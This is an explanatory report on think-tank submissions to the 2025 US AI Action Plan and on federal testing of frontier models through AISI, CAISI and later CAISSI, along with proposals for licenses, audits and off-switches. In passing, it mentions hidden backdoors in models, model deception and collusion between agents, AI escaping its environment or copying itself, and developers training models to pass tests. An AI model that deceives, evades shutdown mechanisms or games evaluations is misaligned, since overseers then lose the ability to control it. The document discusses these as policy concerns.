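# Think-tank submissions to the 2025 America's AI Action Plan

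## The request for comment and the plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, lists what the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence, on matters including data center permits, chip export controls and worker retraining. Before writing it, the administration issued a request for information (RFI), a federal agency's public call for written comments. The government later posted 10,068 of the responses. Most came from private individuals, but several hundred came from organizations. Among these were think tanks and safety-oriented groups, which often submitted long lists of specific recommendations.

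### From the executive order to the plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI. The new order committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025), so the goal was set before the public sent in comments. Trump gave his science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan toward that goal. He also told them to identify agency actions under the Biden order that stood in the way, and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind them.

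The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on February 6 for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Respondents had until March 15, a little over five weeks, and each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages. The notice lists about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open-source development, risks, procurement and export controls, and encourages "concrete AI policy actions". Every response had to include a statement that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy an entire proposal without crediting its author, so we can't tell from the absence of a group's name in the plan whether anyone read its submission.

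A request like this binds officials less than the comment stage of a regulation does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agency proposes a binding rule, the law requires it to consider the comments before it issues the final version. The action plan is not a rule, and the National Science Foundation promised only that officials would take comments "into consideration".

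The responses went online on April 24, according to NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research and ran the request. The office had first removed duplicates and off-topic submissions, leaving 10,068, according to its page of comments received (2025). On April 29 it opened a second request, for a new national strategy on AI research and development, and said it would consider the action-plan responses there too, so a proposal left out of the plan could still influence federal policy.

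The 180 days ended on July 22, and the White House published the plan the next day.

### What the responses contained

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that had also sent in a submission, used AI to read the whole collection. It had begun with a database of 33 comments. Within a week of the official release, it had expanded the database to every response and published the totals in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). A model extracted individual recommendations from the submissions. IFP sorted the organizations into ten types, tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics, and recorded which agency it was addressed to, if any.

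Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses. About 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and IFP judged more than 90% to be extremely short, without substance and negative in tone. About 95% concerned AI and copyright, and many of those discussed the effect on artists. IFP classed 721 submissions as likely to contain substantive policy ideas because they came from organizations. This method would exclude a careful paper by a private citizen and include a thin letter from a trade association. The counts for individuals and organizations leave 34 responses in neither group.

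The extraction produced 4,784 recommendations. The most common topics were "standards & regulation", "infrastructure" and "data & IP". IFP described in detail eight popular topics that overlapped with its own interests, so its write-up has no count for "standards & regulation" or "data & IP".

| Topic | Recommendations | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits, federal land for data centers, new transmission lines |
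| Security | 721 | Security standards for leading AI developers, research on protecting model weights |
| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform for AI specialists, retraining, AI literacy in schools |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard risk evaluations, incident reporting, interpretability research |
| Government procurement | 476 | Faster security approval, commercial contract terms |
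| Basic science | 462 | Federal research money, shared computing power for researchers |
| Export controls | 194 | A larger enforcement budget, controls on more chips, location features |
| Open source | 156 | Funding and computing power for open models, responsible release practices |

A recommendation with multiple tags can appear in more than one row. Recommendations in the same row can also conflict. The 194 on export controls include calls to tighten the rules and calls to streamline them for trusted buyers, although IFP found that the majority were for stronger or more effective controls.

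Think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls. The developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Other AI companies wrote more about selling to the government and about market effects. IFP called the variation between types of organization moderate, so these are differences of emphasis. They still matter for reading the plan, because proposals about permits had support from companies and industry associations, while proposals to collect evidence of risk lacked support from the frontier developers.

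About 12% of the recommendations were directed to the Department of Commerce. Among those that named a recipient, roughly 6% were directed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, or 8% including its AI Safety Institute. About 1% were directed to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that enforces export controls.

IFP published no error rate for these numbers, which a language model produced, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. A model can miss a recommendation, treat a passing remark as a demand, merge two requests that differ in an important detail, or credit a request to the wrong organization. Tran and colleagues measured some of these errors on a similar task, in which a model extracted citations from comments to federal agencies about AI. They compared its output with passages that people had marked by hand.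 About 82% of the citing sentences it returned were right, and it found about 90% of those it should have found, but it found only 65% of author affiliations. Extracting recommendations is probably harder, because they often lack the recognizable form of a citation.

Even trained readers disagree about what counts as a proposal. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, hired political scientists to label each passage in contributions to a French national consultation as a statement, a proposed solution or a supporting reason. Their agreement across the labels was moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and was highest for solutions. Some of the error in any count of proposals therefore comes from ambiguity about what counts as one, and would remain even with a perfect model.

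Having an AI check the extraction is a weak safeguard. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a table of data taken from published studies and asked a language model to review it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed every swap of entries between columns or between sources, and it supplied page numbers to support the wrong entries. A swap between sources would attribute one think tank's proposal to another.

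IFP's database also loses detail by condensing the submissions. The Open Source Initiative, which defines and promotes open-source licensing, thanked IFP for the attention and reported that the database reduced its joint comment with the Apereo Foundation to three recommendations, the first of which was to encourage the development and adoption of open-source AI. A summary that brief cannot settle whether the government did what a group asked, because the answer usually depends on the policy instrument, the agency and whether the measure is binding. If all 4,784 recommendations came from the 721 organizations, the average is between six and seven each, while a single detailed submission can contain nearly forty. IFP's figures are good evidence of what respondents cared about overall, but one has to read a particular group's submission to know what it asked for.

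### The organizations

The wide range of respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable and the Center for a New American Security, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The policy groups did not share an outlook, and several of the more market-minded ones also wanted the government to monitor frontier AI closely.

IFP (2025) calls itself a non-partisan think tank for innovation policy that wants to make it easier to build in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), on the technology-friendly right, wants lighter regulation, more energy and a harder line on China. It also expects AI to match human experts within a few years and wants the government to be able to see what the leading developers are doing. The R Street Institute (2025) promotes "free markets and limited, effective government". It sent two submissions, a general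 one and one from its cybersecurity team, despite the request for one response per institution. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, also favors light regulation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, comes closer to arguing for new rules. In its comment, ARI (2025) proposed a mixture of executive action, White House convening and "carefully targeted regulation", presenting them all as ways to serve the administration's aims of security and competitiveness. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that works on the security risks of advanced AI. Two organizations came to AI through their work on biological threats: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research center on epidemics and biosecurity, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological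 dangers.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) responded jointly with two other Stanford centers. Their submission, Stanford HAI (2025), put open innovation first among four priorities, ahead of scientific research and "evidence-based AI policy".

The request required anyone who filed a response to give their name, but it did not require groups to disclose who funded their work.

### The plan and its legal force

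The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It is 23 pages long, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The pillars contain 30 headed topics, each with a short argument followed by a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm Katten, in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, put the number of actions at over 90. The plan has 103 bullets in total, with 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure and 16 on diplomacy and security. One bullet, on building and updating national-security evaluations of AI, appears twice.

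A typical policy action in the plan names a lead agency and a task. Legally, it is a direction from the White House to the agencies, with no funding or statutory force of its own. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, called the contents "nonbinding policy goals". Marco Rubio, who signed the plan as national security adviser, said in the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the goals "set expectations for the Federal Government". The executive order that led to the plan makes its own implementation subject to available appropriations and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

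An agency that takes up a policy action must therefore use authority from an existing statute and money from a budget Congress has already passed. Some of the bullets are explicit about this. The Department of Labor is to pay for retraining out of "available discretionary funding, where appropriate", and states are to run workforce pilots under existing law. FAI had estimated that robotic laboratories at the Department of Energy would cost $20 million to $40 million. The plan includes an action to "invest in automated cloud-enabled labs" through several agencies but gives no dollar figure.

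The plan's verbs also differ in strength. Agencies must "mandate", as far as practicable, that employees who could benefit from frontier language models have access to them. They need only "explore" a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, which an agency could do by holding one meeting, and "consider" turning a NIST project on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline.

Actions that need few resources and no new authority can move quickly. The plan's first bullet directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP published that request in the Federal Register on September 26, 2025, two months after the plan's release, as *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Work that needs staff is harder. Jessica Ji, an analyst writing in ETO's *AGORA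 AI governance tracker roundup 3*, pointed out that many of the security tasks go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, which already had a long list of priorities. The executive orders Trump signed to accompany the plan set targets and timelines for parts of it. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the remaining items.

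### Adopted, weakened, left out, contradicted

A proposal counts as *adopted* if the plan contains a policy action that does substantially what the submission asked. It is *weakened* if the plan takes up the aim but drops the binding force, the money, the scope or the specific instrument. It is *left out* if nothing in the plan corresponds to it, and *contradicted* if the plan, or government action around it, goes against it. These grades are based on texts and official conduct, and do not show that a submission influenced the plan, since the officials who drafted the plan could have had the same idea without reading the submission.

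Deciding whether a proposal was adopted or weakened takes some judgment. FAI's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed making data-sharing plans "a strict requirement in all grant proposals" and listing every federally funded dataset in a central index. Under the federal plan, agencies reviewing new proposals give researchers credit for datasets they have already released. The plan requires disclosure only of datasets that AI models use in federally funded research. The proposal counts as weakened because the plan keeps its aim but drops most of the requirements.

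FAI's request on focused research organizations is easier to grade. These are teams set up for a limited period to build one scientific tool or dataset, usually something too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. FAI wanted scientists to be able to win federal grants without a university sponsor, and suggested that OSTP direct agencies to experiment with other ways of giving out money, "such as Focused Research Organizations or research collectives". The plan adopted the idea, with a policy action to "use long-term agreements to support Focused-Research Organizations or other similar entities". It is more definite than FAI was about the form of support, because a long-term agreement is a firmer commitment than an experiment, but it doesn't specify an agency, a number of organizations or a date. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), which FAI published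 the day after the plan, lists the item among those in line with FAI's recommendations.

In the same submission, FAI asked the government to review systematically how existing regulation could be used for AI-enabled mass surveillance, and to recommend safeguards. The plan did not adopt this request. FAI argued that AI could produce a world of "perfect compliance". In its view, many laws are tolerable because officials enforce them only occasionally, and cheap automated monitoring would make those laws far stricter without any change to their wording. Its example was the federal recall of Tesla's self-driving software for rolling through stop signs, which human drivers do every day.

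The plan leaves out FAI's proposal to examine the government's own powers of enforcement. It mentions surveillance in a passage about Chinese companies that try to shape international standards, and it makes privacy and civil liberties conditions on other projects, such as building scientific datasets. Those conditions may faintly reflect FAI's concern, but they don't call for the examination it wanted. In the press release, David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto, said the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI" and called the plan a roadmap for doing so. The nearest policy action concerns ideological bias in the models the government buys, not what agencies do with them. FAI otherwise welcomed the plan as "a giant leap in the right direction", but named the lack of a strategy for privacy and civil liberties as its one "major omission" on American values.

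## Government testing of frontier models

When the White House asked for comments in February 2025, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small team the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, was already testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Trump had just ordered a review of Biden's AI policies, and AISI might not have survived it. Several groups asked the administration to keep the institute, or build something like it, and to direct its work toward national security. The plan largely matches that request, although it provides no money for the tests and doesn't guarantee that developers will hand over their models. AISI was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

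### How a national-security test works

Testers start with a specific threat, such as a criminal group breaking into a water company's network, and ask which parts of the attack a model could make easier. The government's team, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its web page.

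Testers then turn the threat into tasks with results they can check. For a cyberattack, they can give the model a copy of software with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. They can't ask a model to make a nerve agent, so for weapons they use stand-ins, such as questions about what a weapon-maker would need to know. ARI suggested one of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the company Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Safety. Such a stand-in can overstate the danger, because someone who has all the right answers can still fail in the laboratory.

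A model on public sale will usually refuse to help with an attack. The refusal is evidence about its safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around them. Developers therefore often give the government versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Testing before release is also useful because developers can fix problems more easily then. Testers don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download it.

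Testers run each task many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also have to look beyond the final result when they test an agent, a system that carries out long sequences of actions by itself. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way, which testers will miss unless they examine every step (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

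After testing, the testers report what the model can do, ideally compared with what people could already do without it. A detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers, so testers have reason to keep part of it secret. The submissions included proposals for deciding who gets the full version.

Developers can run such tests themselves, but one reason for the government to have its own testers is that it knows things developers don't. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the *FMF Response* (2025), it pointed out that the government has weapons expertise and intelligence that nobody outside it has. IFP was more concerned about what developers know and officials don't, and argued that this gap left existing government offices poorly equipped to judge the models.

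Another reason for government testing is independence from developers. Companies also hire private firms to evaluate their models, but as the Associated Press noted, companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. In the plan, the White House also argued for testing on strategic grounds, saying that because American developers are ahead, the risks in their models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will have.

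### What the groups asked for

IFP wanted to keep AISI at NIST but change its job. It thought NIST suited the team because it can hire flexibly, pays well by government standards and is trusted by industry. AISI had already recruited strong technical staff. But IFP thought NIST's mission wasn't focused on national security. It expected that without a clear demand from the White House, AISI would spend its time on documents like NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI.

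It therefore asked the administration to give AISI a national-security mission directly, through the commerce secretary or the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president. AISI would assess American and adversary models using technical information, including the weights of unreleased models, research insights and the specifications of foreign chips. It would use these assessments to predict the consequences for national security and report regularly to the officials who make security decisions.

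AISI would also advise on policies that depend on technical details, such as the parameters in export controls. A rule on chips has to set a threshold for some measure of performance, and officials who choose the wrong threshold will either ban harmless products or let through the chips they meant to stop.

IFP's proposal didn't include compulsory access to models, a budget for AISI or a law to establish it. IFP did ask for more money for the export-control agency in the same submission, so it was willing to request funding where it thought funding was the problem. For AISI, it seems to have thought a clear instruction from the top of government mattered most.

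In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), IAPS was less committed to keeping AISI. It wanted a "Center of Excellence" within NIST to evaluate models and develop standards, and accepted that the government might create one by restructuring, moving or replacing AISI, so the administration could drop the Biden-era institute and still continue its work.

IAPS was more specific than IFP about who would test what. The center would sign agreements with developers for early access to their models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration would develop those for nuclear and radiological capabilities. For chemical and biological risks, the center would work with the health and homeland security departments. IAPS also wanted to keep the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies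 that studies AI's national-security risks.

IAPS wanted NIST to extend its evaluation standards beyond cyberattacks and weapons to cover collusion between AI agents, deception by models and AI's ability to automate AI research.

To show that this was urgent, IAPS wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that models due later in 2025 would likely be able to guide novices through known biological and chemical attacks. The company statements quoted in its footnote are more cautious than that. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model might need stronger safeguards. These statements were still good reasons to build up testing.

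In its first recommendation, ARI said AISI should keep the White House informed about how advances in AI were changing the risks, and test foreign models such as DeepSeek R1 to find out how far ahead the United States was. The findings would go directly to the NSC and OSTP "as appropriate". FAI also wanted the government to be able to see what the leading developers were doing.

The Frontier Model Forum asked for continued support for voluntary government tests before and after a model's release, and for test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It praised NIST and urged the government to work more closely with AISI's British equivalent, which it named, but it didn't mention AISI itself. Its member companies may not have wanted to defend an office whose future was undecided, or may not have minded which office did the testing.

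None of these proposals would have required developers to submit their models for testing. Compulsory testing belongs with the proposals for legal duties, which fared much worse.

### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, before the administration published the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the team stayed at NIST, as IFP had recommended.

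Seven weeks later, the White House gave CAISI a part in 17 of the plan's 103 bullets, counting one repeated bullet twice. Many of these cover work other than testing, such as responding to AI incidents or sharing information about threats. The main testing actions come near the end of the plan. CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", helped by agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and weapons.

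The plan also puts CAISI in charge of assessing adversaries' AI systems and the risks of using them in the American economy. The assessments cover the capabilities of American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and possible backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model misbehave under certain conditions. IFP's submission had warned that nobody has a reliable way to detect backdoors in open models, so CAISI may not yet be able to check for them. The plan's section on free speech also has CAISI study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate".

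Other actions support the testing. CAISI is to work with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the NSC and OSTP to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It is also to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can share what they have learned about building evaluations. NIST, including CAISI, is to publish guidelines for agencies running their own tests. Agencies are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

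| Request | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national-security mission for a testing team at NIST | IFP, IAPS, ARI | CAISI leads evaluations of national-security risks | Adopted |
| Tests of adversary models | IFP, ARI | CAISI assesses their capabilities, security and adoption | Adopted |
| Voluntary government tests of developers' models | Frontier Model Forum | Evaluations "in partnership with" developers | Adopted |
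| Access to unreleased American models | IFP, IAPS | The same partnership, with no mention of early access | Weakened |
| Classified tests by named agencies | IAPS | Collaboration with agencies that have relevant expertise | Weakened |
| Findings sent directly to security officials | IFP, ARI | Shared intelligence on foreign projects, but no route for test results | Weakened |
| Test facilities at national laboratories | Frontier Model Forum | Testbeds where researchers can try out new AI systems and bring them to market | Weakened |
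| Technical advice on export controls | IFP | No role for CAISI in the export-control actions | Left out |
| Tests for deception, collusion and automated AI research | IAPS | Nothing | Left out |
| Cooperation with foreign testing bodies | IAPS, Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | Left out |

The Frontier Model Forum's request receives a different grade from those of IFP and IAPS because of the phrase "in partnership with". The Forum asked for voluntary tests, and a partnership is voluntary. IFP and IAPS wanted the government to examine models before release. A partnership can include that, but a developer could also join one and share only models it has already released.

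A developer that declines to take part loses nothing under the plan. CAISI received no budget for its 17 assignments, and the plan doesn't propose a law to establish the center, so the commerce secretary and the White House can change its mission. These are serious gaps, but IFP hadn't asked for guaranteed access, a budget or a law. The plan is weaker than IFP's proposal mainly because it gives CAISI no direct line to security officials and no role in export controls.

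### What CAISI has done

CAISI went further with American models than the plan required. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which has continued although the plan doesn't mention it.

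These agreements provide much of the early access that IFP and IAPS wanted. The total of 40 evaluations is harder to interpret, because NIST's announcement didn't break it down by model or threat. An evaluation might be anything from a quick run through a few benchmarks to weeks of work by specialists.

CAISI has also tested Chinese models. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. Both models are open-weight, so CAISI could examine them without their developers' cooperation. This makes its access to such foreign models more secure than its access to closed American ones.

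A presentation by NIST (2026) that March listed five focus areas for CAISI: tracking competition with China, spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, supporting its secure deployment, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous capabilities isn't listed by name, though it may come under secure deployment. IFP had worried that AISI would drift into writing guidelines, and this list suggests that CAISI could also drift toward promoting American products.

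Some of the smaller actions have progressed too. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to help the center carry out the plan, through federal jobs or guest research positions. The center has also signed an agreement on AI evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government.

About a year after AISI became CAISI, NIST relaunched a related consortium of companies, universities and other organizations. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the group had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had never made its meetings, goals or accomplishments public. NIST attributed the relaunch to the plan's recommendation and created six task groups, including one on testing and one on chemical and biological security.

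The government has also kept up some cooperation with foreign testers, although the plan doesn't mention it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a network of government bodies that has agreed on a list of practices for automated evaluations. The American institute, then called AISI, founded the network in November 2024.

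The center has remained short of money and staff. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director and one of the plan's three signatories, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

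The center has lost staff, and its leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### The June 2026 order

The government's interest in testing grew sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CBS News's *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that Trump had refused to sign a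 version in May because he thought it could get in the way of America's lead over China.

Unlike the plan, the order makes early access an explicit part of federal policy. Access remains voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

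The order also has the NSA, rather than CAISI, set the classified threshold that determines which models qualify for the 30-day review. The NSA does this after consulting the national cyber director and the government's cybersecurity agency, and NIST helps build the benchmark. IAPS had wanted the NSA to develop classified cyber tests, so the order is closer to IAPS's proposal than the plan was. Later that summer, an official said the framework for carrying out the order was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

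Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but objected to its vague criteria. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, he warned that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government use the process against companies it was fighting with. Anthropic was one such company. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued, but it still welcomed the order.

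The White House said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This responds to people who fear a general licensing system, but it doesn't address Londoño's objection about how officials choose which models to examine.

### Closer to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he had told agencies to adopt in an executive order. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order. The center's stated mission still relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

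CAISSI's place in the government was changing more than its mission. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

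This resembles what IFP and ARI asked for in March 2025. ARI named OSTP, which Kratsios runs, as one of the offices that should receive AISI's findings. But IFP wanted testers at NIST to report their findings to security officials, and it valued NIST partly because industry trusts the agency. If the testers answer to the White House, political officials have more opportunity to influence the findings or withhold them. Critics told the Associated Press they feared findings could be softened in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

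The center has stopped publishing its research, which adds to the worry about independence. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer published reports on the safety of AI systems. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, questioned what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms.

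Testing has grown faster than the rules for it. The government has carried out dozens of evaluations, but the threshold for its pre-release review is secret and developers can refuse to take part. Some of this secrecy is arguably reasonable, because a public list of the exact tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on the test. But these risks don't justify withholding every report, since CAISI earlier published assessments of Chinese models.

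## Legal duties for AI developers

Some groups asked for laws that would require developers to obtain a license, submit to audits or report incidents. Others, equally worried about advanced AI, asked mostly for voluntary measures. The plan placed no new testing or reporting duty on developers, and the government's tests are voluntary. A few of the rejected ideas have since reappeared, mainly as state laws or voluntary commitments.

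### Licenses, bans and off-switches

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) made the most demanding proposal. ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the security risks of advanced AI, thought that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can might be only two to four years away. It wanted Congress to turn AISI into an independent regulator, led by commissioners from both parties and possibly funded by fees from the companies it regulated. A board of experts would be able to order developers to shut down dangerous models.

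The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license would cover any model whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The applicant would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the system down.
- A compute license would cover cloud services and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
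- An application license would cover companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare each product's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and was not significantly more capable.

The compute license would apply to fairly small sites. Roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach 10^17 operations per second at their rated speed. A site running at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid oversight by splitting a training run among several sites, but it also covers operators that could never train a frontier model alone.

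ControlAI also wanted to ban developers from building AI that surpasses humans in general tasks, escapes its assigned environment, or improves other AI systems, even if the model is below the thresholds. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI could cover a coding assistant that helps an engineer write training software, so the regulator would have needed to define it much more narrowly.

Van Beek (2025) made a similar case in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank focused on advanced AI. He had advised John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, for 20 years. He presented several proposals as ways to protect the presidency. He wanted a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, including systems that can improve or copy themselves. He didn't say how officials would identify such a system before someone built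 it, or when the moratorium would end.

Van Beek was more specific about off-switches, proposing federal rules that would require developers of large models to install a mechanism that automatically stops a system when it behaves dangerously. Only a person could restart the system. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which stops a system unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Developers would have to test these mechanisms regularly. These rules would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model could try to remove the switch.

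He also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency, to investigate AI that is more persuasive than humans. He proposed that Congress let the FTC fine the companies responsible, and that the government eventually ban such models.

### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made outside audits its first priority. The executive summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) asked the administration to "introduce" third-party national-security audits of advanced AI. Its press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), made clear that the audits would be mandatory for developers. They were meant to help security agencies understand the threats and check how secure the leading models were. The group also wanted the government to insist that frontier developers take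 part in emergency planning.

Van Beek wanted NIST to list the kinds of incidents that companies must always report. These would include breaches of AI systems, model flaws that attackers could exploit, and failures of AI in critical infrastructure. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical incident and would have to describe its effects, the systems and data involved, and their response.

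NIST couldn't impose this requirement by itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) pointed out in its submission that NIST writes voluntary standards and has no regulatory authority. Van Beek called the new instructions "guidelines" but also said that companies must follow them, and for that Congress or another agency would have had to make them binding.

ARI preferred a voluntary system in which frontier developers would confidentially report dangerous or harmful behavior by their models to policymakers. A company may be more candid if its report can't lead to a penalty, but it may also withhold the incidents that would embarrass it most, which are often the ones officials most need to know about.

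Another way to get incident reports was to classify AI as critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as essential infrastructure so that it could collect data on cyber incidents. IAPS asked for AI and advanced computing to become a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security responsible for it. A 2022 law directs the government to write rules requiring many critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Depending on how officials wrote the rules, the designation could have brought AI developers under this reporting duty, which IAPS never requested directly. The duty would have covered cyber incidents but not every kind of dangerous behavior by a model.

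ARI and Van Beek both wanted to protect employees who report dangerous activity. ARI proposed protecting them "even if that activity is not clearly illegal". Few laws deal specifically with the safety of frontier models, so an employee might see the company skip a safety test it had promised to run, yet be unable to name a law it had broken. ARI suggested copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's program for handling safety concerns.

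Van Beek wanted officials to work with Congress on a program with a secure reporting platform and protection against retaliation. It would cover signs that developers were losing control of an AI system, as well as "ideological bias", a concern of the administration. Including bias might have made the White House more likely to support the program, but at the risk that safety warnings would be lost among political complaints.

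### Conditions and voluntary measures

ARI wanted some binding requirements but looked for ways to impose them without a new law. It proposed that developers of the most advanced models that wanted government contracts should have to show that they had strong safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence agencies would also offer to attack developers' systems to find weaknesses. Developers could decline, but they would then lose access to defense and other sensitive contracts. A developer that leased federal land for its data centers would have to take part.

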